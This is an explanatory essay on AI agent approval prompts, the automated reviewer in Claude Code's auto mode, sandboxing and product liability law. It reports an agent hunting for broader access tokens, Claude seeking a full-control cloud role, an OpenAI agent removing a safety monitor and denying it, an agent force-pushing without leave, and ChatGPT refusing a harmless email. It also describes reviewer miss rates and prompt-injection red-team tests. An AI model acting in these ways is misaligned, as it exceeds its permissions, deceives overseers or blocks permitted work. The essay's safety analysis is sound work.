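The software correctly predicted 85.1% of a person's decisions when it had her past decisions, and 66.9% when it had none. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised the lower figure by 10.8 points. The most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

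People allowed about 69% of the requests in the data, so a program that allowed every request would have beaten the 66.9%. It would also have shared everything that people wanted to keep private, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Even with past decisions, the software allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Out of 1,000 such requests, people would refuse about 307, and the software would allow about 47 of those.

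The test was also easier than real life. Wu and colleagues counted only the cases in which someone chose "always share" or "never share" and left out those in which the person wanted to be asked again, so most of the doubtful cases, where a wrong guess is most likely, were missing. Accuracy also varied between people. The software got more than 90% right for about a third of them, but only 49% for one person who shared freely about travel and health and refused requests about money and shopping.

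### Is a predicted yes consent?

Correctly predicting that someone would agree isn't the same as getting her agreement. If a neighbour takes your car because he has rightly guessed that you wouldn't mind, he still took it without your permission. For consent, European data protection law also requires a clear affirmative act by the user, so a prediction isn't enough.

Medicine uses predicted preferences for patients who can't decide for themselves. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that in many countries a relative or other surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a principle called substituted judgement. An adult who is capable of deciding makes her own choice. The typical user of an AI agent may be busy, but she is capable of deciding whether to share her passport number.

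Ethicists disagree about what makes a prediction respectful, even for patients who can't decide for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes the view that getting the right answer is enough and the opposing view that the method matters. On one version of the second view, a prediction should rest only on information that the patient would accept as relevant to her own preferences. That probably includes her past decisions but may not include her age and sex. Wu and colleagues' software uses all of these, so a user could reasonably complain that it had shared her data partly because other women in their forties share theirs. The predictor's proposers later answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, which accepts that some objections have weight but denies that they are reasons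 not to develop the technology.

The best defence of predicted permission is that the user can consent to the predictor. People often hand decisions to secretaries and accountants, and few would say this violates their autonomy. But the user is agreeing to something like "share what I would probably share", which is very broad. If O'Neill is right about specificity, agreeing to that isn't agreeing to each disclosure that follows. This matters when the predictor allows the user's passport number to be shared, though hardly at all when it allows the same for her taste in films.

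A predicted refusal is easier to justify than a predicted approval, because a user who disagrees with a refusal is annoyed but can usually grant permission later. It therefore makes sense to require much more confidence before the software allows something than before it refuses. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, using 14,682 decisions by 307 people about phone app permissions. With the strictest threshold for approval, the software handled 64.3% of requests and never allowed anything the person had refused. But in 30% of the decisions it made, it refused something the person had allowed. Users would probably switch off an assistant that was wrong that often, even if its mistakes were safe.

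### When the past decisions were careless

Suppose a tired user has approved 100 requests in a row, including five she would have refused if she had read them. A program that learns from her record to always predict "yes" would match her decisions with 100% accuracy, but it would give her no protection because it would repeat all five mistakes. It would also remove the prompts at which she might have noticed a mistake when she was less tired.

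Two studies suggest this worry is realistic. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when it seemed necessary. In Groschupp and colleagues' study, participants refused only 55% of requests that brought the user no apparent benefit or were unrelated to the app's purpose. The apps were well known, which may have led people to trust them too readily.

In Groschupp and colleagues' main test, each participant wrote a short statement about her attitude to privacy. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then made decisions based on that statement rather than on her past decisions. The statement raised the model's agreement with the participant's own decisions only from 66.5% to 70.4%. But some of the disagreement was useful, because the model refused about 87% of the unjustified requests, many more than the participants did.

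The researchers then showed participants some of the model's decisions and its reasons. Participants sided with the model in 59.8% of cases where it had refused something they had allowed, but in only 27.3% of cases where it had allowed something they had refused. Many of the original approvals were evidently not firm preferences. But plausible explanations may have persuaded some people, and the study can't separate persuasion from better judgement.

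A model that only copies a user's past decisions can't correct them. It might be more useful for writing better prompts, such as "You usually allow this, but the app doesn't need your contacts to show you a map." The user would still decide, with information she had probably overlooked. If a company wants to train software on past decisions, it should at least use ones that people made with time to think, rather than clicks made at the end of a long day.

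### Whether the gains last for weeks

All these results come from short sessions. The ConLeash sessions lasted about an hour, the ledger study took 20 minutes, and Yan's simulated day took 11 minutes on average. The phone-app experiment by Vance and colleagues lasted three weeks, which was long enough for people to become much less careful. A new kind of prompt may get attention partly because it is new, and people could be skipping the ledger's carefully worded consequence by the hundredth time they see it.

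Unsafe requests were also unusually common. Half of the requests in the ledger study were unsafe, for example, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. Someone whose agent does something dangerous once a month would rarely be reminded. The ledger might still help, because a clear statement is easier to notice than an obscure command, but nobody has measured how much it would help.

Permissions can also widen over weeks. The photographer might allow one folder on Monday, the whole website on Wednesday and the entire disk the following week, each time because the agent had a sensible reason to ask. After that, ConLeash would rarely prompt him when the agent read ordinary files. It doesn't yet support permissions that expire, such as "allow for today", so the agent would keep the wider access after the job was over.

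When the assistant in Wu and colleagues' study asked for unnecessary data, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. Visible mistakes seem to make some people more careful, so months of good service could make them less careful. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about which everyday tasks people would hand to an agent, calls for long-term studies of whether users keep the same boundaries after successes, failures and changes in trust.

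A convincing trial would follow several hundred people for two or three months while they used an agent for their own work. The researchers would assign prompt designs at random and occasionally insert a harmless request that looked dangerous. If a design helps, people should refuse those requests about as often in the last week as in the first, and still approve the work they want done.

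## Technical limits that do not depend on approval

Even a good approval prompt protects only the people who read it, so safety engineers would try other protections first. Under what they call the hierarchy of controls, they remove the hazard if possible, then guard against whatever remains, and only then warn people. A furniture workshop with a dangerous saw can buy its wood ready cut, fit a guard over the blade, or put up a sign. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health uses a longer version with five levels, in which training, procedures and warnings rank fourth, above only protective equipment such as gloves.

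The order reflects how much each measure depends on people behaving well. A sign works only if every worker obeys it every time, whereas removing a saw prevents injuries from it however workers behave. But removing a hazard often means giving up something useful, such as a saw that a furniture workshop may need.

### An agent that can delete files

When the assistant clearing space on a laptop deleted the only copy of its owner's photos, her only protection was a dialog warning that deletion was permanent. The company could have removed the hazard by giving the assistant no way to delete anything. The assistant would then have listed the large and duplicate files for the owner to delete herself, which is safer but leaves her with much of the work. The company could also have added a guard, such as a few lines of ordinary code that block deletion of a "duplicate" unless an identical file exists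 elsewhere, or made the assistant move files to a trash folder.

An approval prompt mainly reduces the share of dangerous actions that get past the user. Technical limits reduce the number of dangerous actions or the damage each one does, and they work even if the user never looks at the screen.

Suppose an assistant makes ten bad deletions a year, each costing its user $500. If she catches 13.6% of them at an approval prompt, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, she loses 10 × 0.864 × $500, or $4,320. If she has no prompt but can recover 95% of the files from the trash, she loses 10 × 0.05 × $500, or $250. A prompt would need a 95% catch rate to do as well as this trash folder. All the figures in this example are hypothetical except the 13.6%.

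### Sandboxes

According to Anthropic's documentation, a permission mode determines whether Claude Code asks before an action, and a sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. A sandbox can therefore limit an action that nobody understood. The photographer who approved `python3 setup.py` didn't know that the installer would steal his SSH key. If the command had run in a sandbox that held only his website's files, it couldn't have read the key.

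A sandbox protects everything outside it but very little inside. The agent could still have wrecked the website, because it needs the site's files inside the sandbox to do its job.

A sandbox also takes work to maintain. Anthropic describes its own as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. The photographer's agent has to download the gallery software, so he must let it reach at least one website. Next week it may need another for fonts and a third for maps. If he gets tired of this and allows every website, a malicious installer can send out anything in the sandbox, such as his customers' private galleries.

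When a command fails in the sandbox, Codex and Cursor offer to rerun it outside it. This makes the sandbox less annoying, but the user's protection then depends on a prompt again, and the prompt appears when she is impatient for the command to work.

### Narrow credentials

A credential, such as a password or an access token, proves to another system that a program may use it. Companies can issue credentials with narrow permissions, like a token that can read only one calendar or a payment card with a $50 limit. The calendar service or the bank enforces the limit, so it holds even if a prompt injection takes over the agent completely.

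The agent must not be able to find a broader credential, though. In one example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking. In another case, which Anthropic described in August, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, but the automated reviewer stopped it.

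Technical limits can make tasks fail halfway. An agent with a card limited to $50 can't book a $51 train ticket. Somebody also has to create a suitable credential for each kind of job, and many services don't offer credentials that are narrow enough.

### Actions that can be undone

Trash folders, backups, a short delay before an email goes out, and version control, which records earlier versions of a project, can all make actions reversible. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review partly because developers can inspect the changes afterwards in version control. Version control doesn't protect work they haven't saved there yet, so the automated reviewer now receives the project's current status before it evaluates a command that could discard such work.

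Making actions reversible reduces an agent's usefulness less than most limits do, because the agent can still do the whole task. But files in the trash still take up space, which is inconvenient if the task was to free some, and holding an email so that it can be cancelled makes it arrive late. The user also has to notice the mistake before the trash empties, and reversibility does almost nothing for leaked secrets.

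### Rules in ordinary code

People often tell an agent in plain language never to delete anything. Anthropic points out that such instructions affect what Claude tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows. Permission rules determine what Claude Code allows, and ordinary software enforces them. A rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, including bypass mode. An organisation can put these rules in settings that its employees can't override.

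A limit enforced by ordinary code applies the same way however persuasive a request is and however many came before it, but the code can't make sensible exceptions. A rule against sending files outside the company would prevent a payroll leak, but it would also block an invoice to a client. Whoever writes the rule has to foresee both the dangerous cases and the legitimate ones.

The code that enforces the rules can also have faults. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 permission systems they surveyed had enforcement code that had been mathematically proved correct. They think such a proof would be worth doing, since that code is a relatively small part of any agent.

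### Rules in the model

A company can also train the model to refuse. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, and announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

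Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's AI rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. These limits matter most when the user is the source of the danger, since someone who wants help with an attack will approve every consent prompt.

Users can explicitly override the rule most relevant to deleted photographs, which is that the model should control and communicate side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), comparing the new and old texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that OpenAI had moved this rule down from the top level, which only OpenAI can change. The "red line" principles hadn't changed. Mowshowitz was sad about the move, though according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI also added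 a note that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the job or acting indirectly.

Model rules can also block harmless requests. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email that they had worded like a prompt injection. ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks, even though they had written the email themselves and wanted to send it.

Rules that users can't switch off don't always work either. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin notes that OpenAI had reported a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. In an earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk. A properly configured sandbox can make an action impossible, whereas training only makes the model likely to refuse it.

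### How auto mode replaces the prompt

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with an AI model's judgement. When the agent proposes an action, the process is roughly this:

1. Ordinary code applies the permission rules. If a rule forbids the action, Claude Code blocks it, and if a rule demands a prompt, the user still sees one.
2. Reading and searching files go ahead, as do most edits inside the project.
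3. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the automated reviewer, which is a second AI model. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is supposed to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the reviewer considers the action again, this time reasoning at length.
5. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

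The reviewer started with more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and skipping the checks on systems that other people share. By default it trusts only the current project and the places where that project's code is already stored. If Anthropic's server can't reach a verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it.

Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, to keep the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds the pages and files the agent has read, because they can contain prompt injections. A separate check screens that material and warns the agent if something looks suspicious.

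In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tries to delete it. The reviewer should block this, because the job could belong to someone else. An approval prompt would have shown the user a job name close to the one they expected, and they might have approved the deletion.

### The published error rates

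In March 2026 Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The table shows what the second look changes:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

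The second look cuts the false alarms from about 850 to 40, but the reviewer then misses about nine of the 52 overreaching actions instead of three or four. Anthropic accepted more risk to make the product bearable, which seems reasonable for most coding but would be harder to justify for an agent with access to a hospital's patient records.

Because there were only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might be more likely to miss.

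Results looked better in later tests, for which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even in bypass mode, only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves must have provided nearly all the protection. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence of what a reviewer can add, because its automated reviewer cut the success rate from 19% with full access to 5.8%. The results are less useful for comparing the two companies, because the test left out the safeguards in their own browser tools and OpenAI had released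 a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published.

### From option to default

Auto mode began as an option for people who would otherwise have used bypass mode. It became Claude Code's default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and most Claude apps were due to follow in late October. By late November, Claude Code started in auto mode by default in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, although organisations using Anthropic's settings for the US health privacy law still started with manual approval.

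The change also makes the agent more useful, since it can work for hours without stopping. Anthropic says that among business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The mode may account for only part of the difference, because the people who chose it may already have been keener users.

Anthropic still warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. People who never chose the mode are probably the least likely to have read the warning.

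### Most misses came from misreading consent

Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions the reviewer missed, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user hadn't mentioned doing that. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated this as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but hadn't found a change that did more good than harm.

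This is the problem O'Neill saw at Alder Hey, where consent to the removal of "tissue" didn't cover organs. A reviewer that reads "clean up" has to decide which actions those words cover, and a competent human assistant could get that wrong too.

Anthropic can't solve this by leaving out what the user said. It tried a version of the reviewer that received only the agent's actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked some that users had plainly asked for, because whether an action like deleting a folder is fine often depends on whether the owner wants it gone.

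Anthropic's documentation now sets a fairly strict standard for user authorisation. A general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. Users can override many of the reviewer's rules only by describing the exact action in their message.

So auto mode still relies on consent, but infers it from what the user has already typed. This is better for users who would have clicked "Allow" 200 times without reading. But if the reviewer misjudges their words, they may not find out until the damage is done. A request can also be specific without being informed. A beginner who copies "force-push this branch" from an online forum has named the exact action, so the reviewer may allow it even though the beginner doesn't know what it will overwrite.

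### Hard denies

The reviewer also has rules that no request can override, not even an explicit instruction from the user. Anthropic calls these "hard denies". The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside server, and organisations can add their own.

Hard denies are strong defaults that users can bypass. They apply only in auto mode, and Anthropic explains that a user who wants to run a blocked action can leave auto mode or run the command herself. Users can also replace the built-in list with their own.

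These limits are still worth having. The agent can't unlock a hard deny by claiming that the user wants the upload, and a user who has to change modes has time to wonder why. The protection is much weaker if a fraudster has convinced her that the upload is necessary, or if she is in a hurry. If she switches to bypass mode to get one file through and forgets to switch back, the reviewer will check nothing else she does that afternoon, including actions it would have blocked without any dispute.

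Rules written in ordinary code last longer because they hold in every mode. Someone who wrote such a rule for herself can still delete it, but an employee whose company controls the settings can't. A self-employed photographer has no administrator, so unless the product comes with limits he can't remove, he has only defaults that he can change himself.

### One policy for everybody

Michael and Roesner object that a single policy can't suit every user, and their example of a rule that lets only recognised airlines receive passport details supports this. Fixed limits also create a political problem, because the company decides what people may do with their own files and accounts. Users who find the limits unreasonable may switch to a product with none.

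This is a good argument against fixing everything, but a company can set a fixed minimum and let people choose their own settings above it. In Claude Code, for example, employees can add personal rules for the automated reviewer but can't remove their organisation's. However, an exception that an employee adds can override some of the organisation's softer rules. Anthropic warns that combining personal and organisational rules in this way is "not a hard policy boundary" and directs organisations to the rules in ordinary code for anything that must never happen.

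Michael and Roesner also give an example where the user shouldn't have the final say. A customer service agent deals with thousands of people who want different things. None of them should be able to set its permissions, because a thief could then use it to get into other customers' accounts.

The best candidates for a fixed minimum are actions that few users need an agent to perform and that are either hard to undo or harmful to other people. The passport rule is a poor candidate because many people want help with bookings and the risk is mostly their own. Erasing backups and widening the agent's own permissions are much better candidates.

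Such limits inconvenience users little because they restrict only the agent. If an agent is barred from erasing backups, the laptop's owner can still erase them herself. Suppose five users in a thousand want to do this each year, and it takes each of them two minutes by hand. The rule then adds ten minutes of work a year across all thousand users, and it could save someone's only copy of ten years of photographs.

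For consumer products, the company usually decides which limits go into the minimum. It loses customers when its limits are annoying, so it has a reason to keep them few, and it can change them whenever it likes. OpenAI, for example, let users override the principle on side effects just by publishing a new edition of its Model Spec.

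## Legal duties that a user cannot waive

A non-waivable duty is a legal obligation that no contract can remove or limit. A company can't loosen it the way it can loosen its own technical limits, and still owes it to a user who accepted the terms, went past the warning and clicked "Allow". For AI users, the most important of these duties come from product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products.

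### Defects and warnings in US law

American product liability law grew out of mass production, which left buyers unable to judge what they were buying or to deal with the people who made it. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending this law to social media, largely credits its development to Roger Traynor, a California Supreme Court justice. Traynor argued that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries because they can anticipate hazards and insure against them, while injured customers usually can't. A liability clause in an AI company's terms roughly reverses this by leaving the cost with the user.

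A product can be defective in three ways. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a single item, such as a cracked bottle, and rarely matters for software because every copy is the same. A design defect makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous. The third kind of defect is the company's failure to warn people about a foreseeable risk.

California courts have two tests for a design defect. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, given the cost and feasibility of a safer design. One assistant permanently deleted its owner's only copy of her photographs. Most people would probably expect a tidying tool not to do that, and a trash folder is a cheap alternative.

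The warning she saw in the company's dialog wouldn't excuse the company if it could reasonably have designed the danger out, according to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. In 1998 the Texas Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a mechanic who was injured when a 16-inch tyre he had mounted on a 16.5-inch wheel exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this mismatch, but the manufacturer lost because it could have used a safer design. Under this rule, as in safety engineering, design changes take priority over warnings. The rule offers little protection when a product, such as a kitchen knife, can't be made safe without making it useless.

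Companies can also argue assumption of risk, meaning that the injured person knew about the danger and chose to face it. This defence once defeated many claims outright, but most states now treat it as a kind of fault and reduce the compensation in proportion. It depends on what the person actually knew, so it is a poor fit for a user who clicked "Allow" without reading. She may have known that AI agents make mistakes, but not that this folder held the only copy of her files.

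In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida explained that, under Florida law, a person who didn't read a product's warning label can't win a claim for failure to warn, and neither can a person who already knew the risk. In both cases, a better warning would presumably have changed nothing. A user who didn't read the warning can still bring a separate claim that the product's design was defective.

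She also can't sign that claim away if the product injures her. According to the Restatement, disclaimers and waivers don't bar claims against commercial sellers for harm that new products do to people. For services, however, courts in many states will enforce waivers, such as a form that releases a gym from liability for ordinary negligence. American courts also tend to leave purely financial losses to contract law. The liability cap in the contract would therefore probably still apply to the user whose agent paid a forged $4,000 invoice, even if the agent was a defective product.

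### Is a chatbot a product?

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but allows other things to count if people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian says it is unclear whether strict liability applies to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service. That tradition may be weaker than it sounds, since the case Ayanian cites for it was about taxing programs delivered on punch cards.

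*Garcia* is the best-known ruling on an AI chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, became attached to characters on the app Character.AI and died by suicide in 2024. His mother sued over what the characters had said to him and over the app's design, complaining that it didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. In May 2025 the court held that the app was a product for her claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

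This was an early ruling by a trial court, which had to take her allegations as true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The distinction is also hard to apply, since a language model's design affects everything it writes.

Social media cases show how far judges still disagree. SCOCAblog describes three approaches in California:

- In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the state court held that social media platforms are services and threw out the product claims. The plaintiff won anyway in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent.
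- The federal court handling many similar lawsuits declined to call whole platforms products, but held that particular features could be.
- In *Neville v. Snap*, a state court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and left the question open until it had more facts.

*K.G.M.* shows that a company can lose a case without strict liability. But the plaintiff then has to prove that the company was careless, and a waiver may have more force.

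The lawsuits about ChatGPT haven't settled the question either. A February order in the Superior Court of California titled the cases *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but that title doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, even though related cases were continuing in state court, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). State and federal courts could therefore give different answers.

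An agent that destroys files should be an easier case than a chatbot that encourages despair, because the harm comes from what the software did rather than from an idea it expressed. The *Garcia* court relied on an earlier Florida case that drew a similar distinction. A pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver, and the judge treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned a defect in the app itself.

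### The European directive

Software is a product under Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which settles for the EU a question American judges are still arguing about. This applies whether or not the user pays for the software. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless.

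The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) mentions AI systems and covers software that people use over the internet. It excludes information itself, including the content of e-books and media files. A company could try to use that exclusion when a chatbot's words caused the harm, so a version of the argument in *Garcia* may arise in Europe.

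Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and the product's ability to keep learning after release. They look at what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a company can't lower the standard by persuading one customer to expect less.

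According to the preamble, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as machinery users' mistakes "resulting from a lack of concentration" or the predictable behaviour of children. The first example also describes approval fatigue well. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

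Under Article 15 of the directive, no contractual provision may limit or exclude the company's liability to the injured person. A clause capping damages at $100 or making the user bear the "sole risk" has no effect on a claim under the directive.

A court may still reduce or refuse compensation under Article 13 if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. But a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the company owes the injured person. If a prompt injection exploits a defect in an agent, the company can't defend against the user's claim by blaming whoever planted the text.

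Several other rules help people who can't inspect the software. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company fails to do so. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company may rebut either presumption. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove that defence for some products.

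### When the directive starts to apply

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries, including the European Parliament's own, give the original wording, "after 9 December 2026". The old directive covers products sold before 9 December, so under that wording neither directive applied to a product launched on the 9th. The EU corrected this on 7 May 2026.

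An AI agent that went on sale in October 2026 stays under the old directive, which doesn't mention software, unless an update substantially modifies it. Such an update counts as a new release and brings the agent under the new rules. A small fix wouldn't qualify, but an update that let an email assistant make payments might, if the company hadn't foreseen the change in its first risk assessment and the change made the assistant more dangerous. Companies update AI products so often that many will probably come under the new rules fairly soon, though users may have trouble proving when.

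A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Michot and Kristensen (2026) wrote in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* that these laws were still pending in May, and they expected differences between countries to remain. An individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, she would have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

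### One click and a folder of photographs

Suppose the woman who clicked "Allow" and lost her photographs lives in an EU country that has put the directive into national law, and the assistant first went on sale on 10 December 2026. The directive covers the assistant as a product, and it covers the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes. She would argue that the public is entitled to expect such a tool to check for a second copy or use a trash folder. The company would point out that its warning was accurate, but a warning alone can't make a defective assistant safe. Her inattention after a dozen harmless deletions was also foreseeable. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and a court could take such published results into account.

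Her click can reduce the compensation a court awards her. Suppose a specialist charges €800 to recover some of the files and the court blames her for a quarter of the damage. She would receive €600. If her country also allows €2,000 for distress, she would receive three-quarters of €2,800, or €2,100. These figures are invented, and a court could blame her for much more or for nothing. The same lapse of attention can count both as behaviour the company should have designed for and as her own fault, and the directive contains no formula for dividing responsibility between them.

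If she had typed "permanently delete the folder called Photos 2019 copy", her claim would be much weaker. The public probably isn't entitled to expect software to refuse a clear order to delete an ordinary folder. Her specific instruction would also be better evidence of what she wanted than her approval of the assistant's suggestion.

The directive also leaves out a good deal of what can go wrong with an agent:

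| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Cost of recovering private files | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Distress at losing the photographs | Only if national law allows it |
| Files used partly for work | No |
| Photographs leaked to a stranger | No, though data protection law may help |
| Money an agent paid to a fraudster | No |

The directive covers property such as a laptop unless its owner uses it exclusively for work, but it excludes compensation for lost data that had any professional use. The photographer whose agent wrecked his customers' galleries would therefore get no compensation for them under the directive.

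The rules on loss can also produce a perverse result. If the photographs are gone for good, there may be no recovery bill, and family pictures have no market price. Michot and Kristensen note that each country decides whether to compensate for the distress of losing irreplaceable photographs. In a country that doesn't, the company could owe the family the least when the photographs can't be recovered.

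If she can restore the files from a backup for free, she may have no financial loss to claim. This gives companies a reason to make deletions reversible, which would protect her better than a lawsuit.

For agents that shop and pay bills, the most serious gap is probably the one for lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. ActuIA explains that a firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but that this liability will not cover lost money. Users may instead have claims under banking or contract law, but those claims are also limited.

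### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, is the most direct U.S. proposal to stop AI companies contracting out of liability. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. It would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care.

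To prove a careless design, a claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A developer wouldn't have to warn about open and obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk isn't obvious to anyone under 18.

Under Title II, a company's terms and conditions couldn't include language that waives a user's rights, restricts where or how she can sue, or "unreasonably limits liability" for the harms the bill covers. Any such language would be unenforceable. Clauses that force users into arbitration or forbid class actions would probably fail. A cap on damages might survive if a court found it reasonable, so the bill leaves more room for limits than the European directive does.

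It covers more kinds of harm, though, including financial and reputational injury, so the user who lost $4,000 to a forged invoice could bring a claim. She would still have to prove that the agent was defective or the developer careless.

The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, and a deployer may be liable for the harm if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Read literally, the bill could make a woman liable in place of a bankrupt start-up because her email agent leaked a friend's address. The sponsors presumably had businesses in mind, and an amendment could easily fix this.

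As of June 2026, the bill's last action was its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it became law, states could still have stronger protections.

### What the EU forbids outright

Liability law lets a company sell a dangerous product and pay for the damage. The EU's AI Act bans some practices altogether, most of them since February 2025:

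| Practice | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm | None |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm | None |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified or unrelated disadvantages | None |
| Collecting faces in bulk from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | None |
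| Predicting crimes purely from someone's profile or personality | Support for a human assessment based on facts about a crime |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, including for the police |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person |
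| Realistic sexual images of identifiable people | Explicit consent of the person shown |
| Child sexual abuse material | None |

Only the ban on sexual images, which covers nudification apps, makes an exception in its text if the person affected consents. The Act's preamble also allows for lawful medical treatment that might otherwise look like manipulation, such as psychotherapy with a patient's explicit consent.

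An employee's consent, even if sincere, doesn't make it lawful for her employer to read her mood from a camera. One reason is that the imbalance of power between them makes it hard to know whether she agreed voluntarily. The ban also protects colleagues who want to refuse, because the employer may not ask them, so nobody can treat their refusal as suspicious.

The ban on manipulation matters most to people who use chatbots, but it has a high threshold. It applies only if a system materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. A flattering chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking until midnight might not meet that threshold. If a chatbot does meet it, the company can't defend itself by showing that the user accepted its terms.

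### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it demands more than an approval prompt. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

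When certain systems identify a person from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

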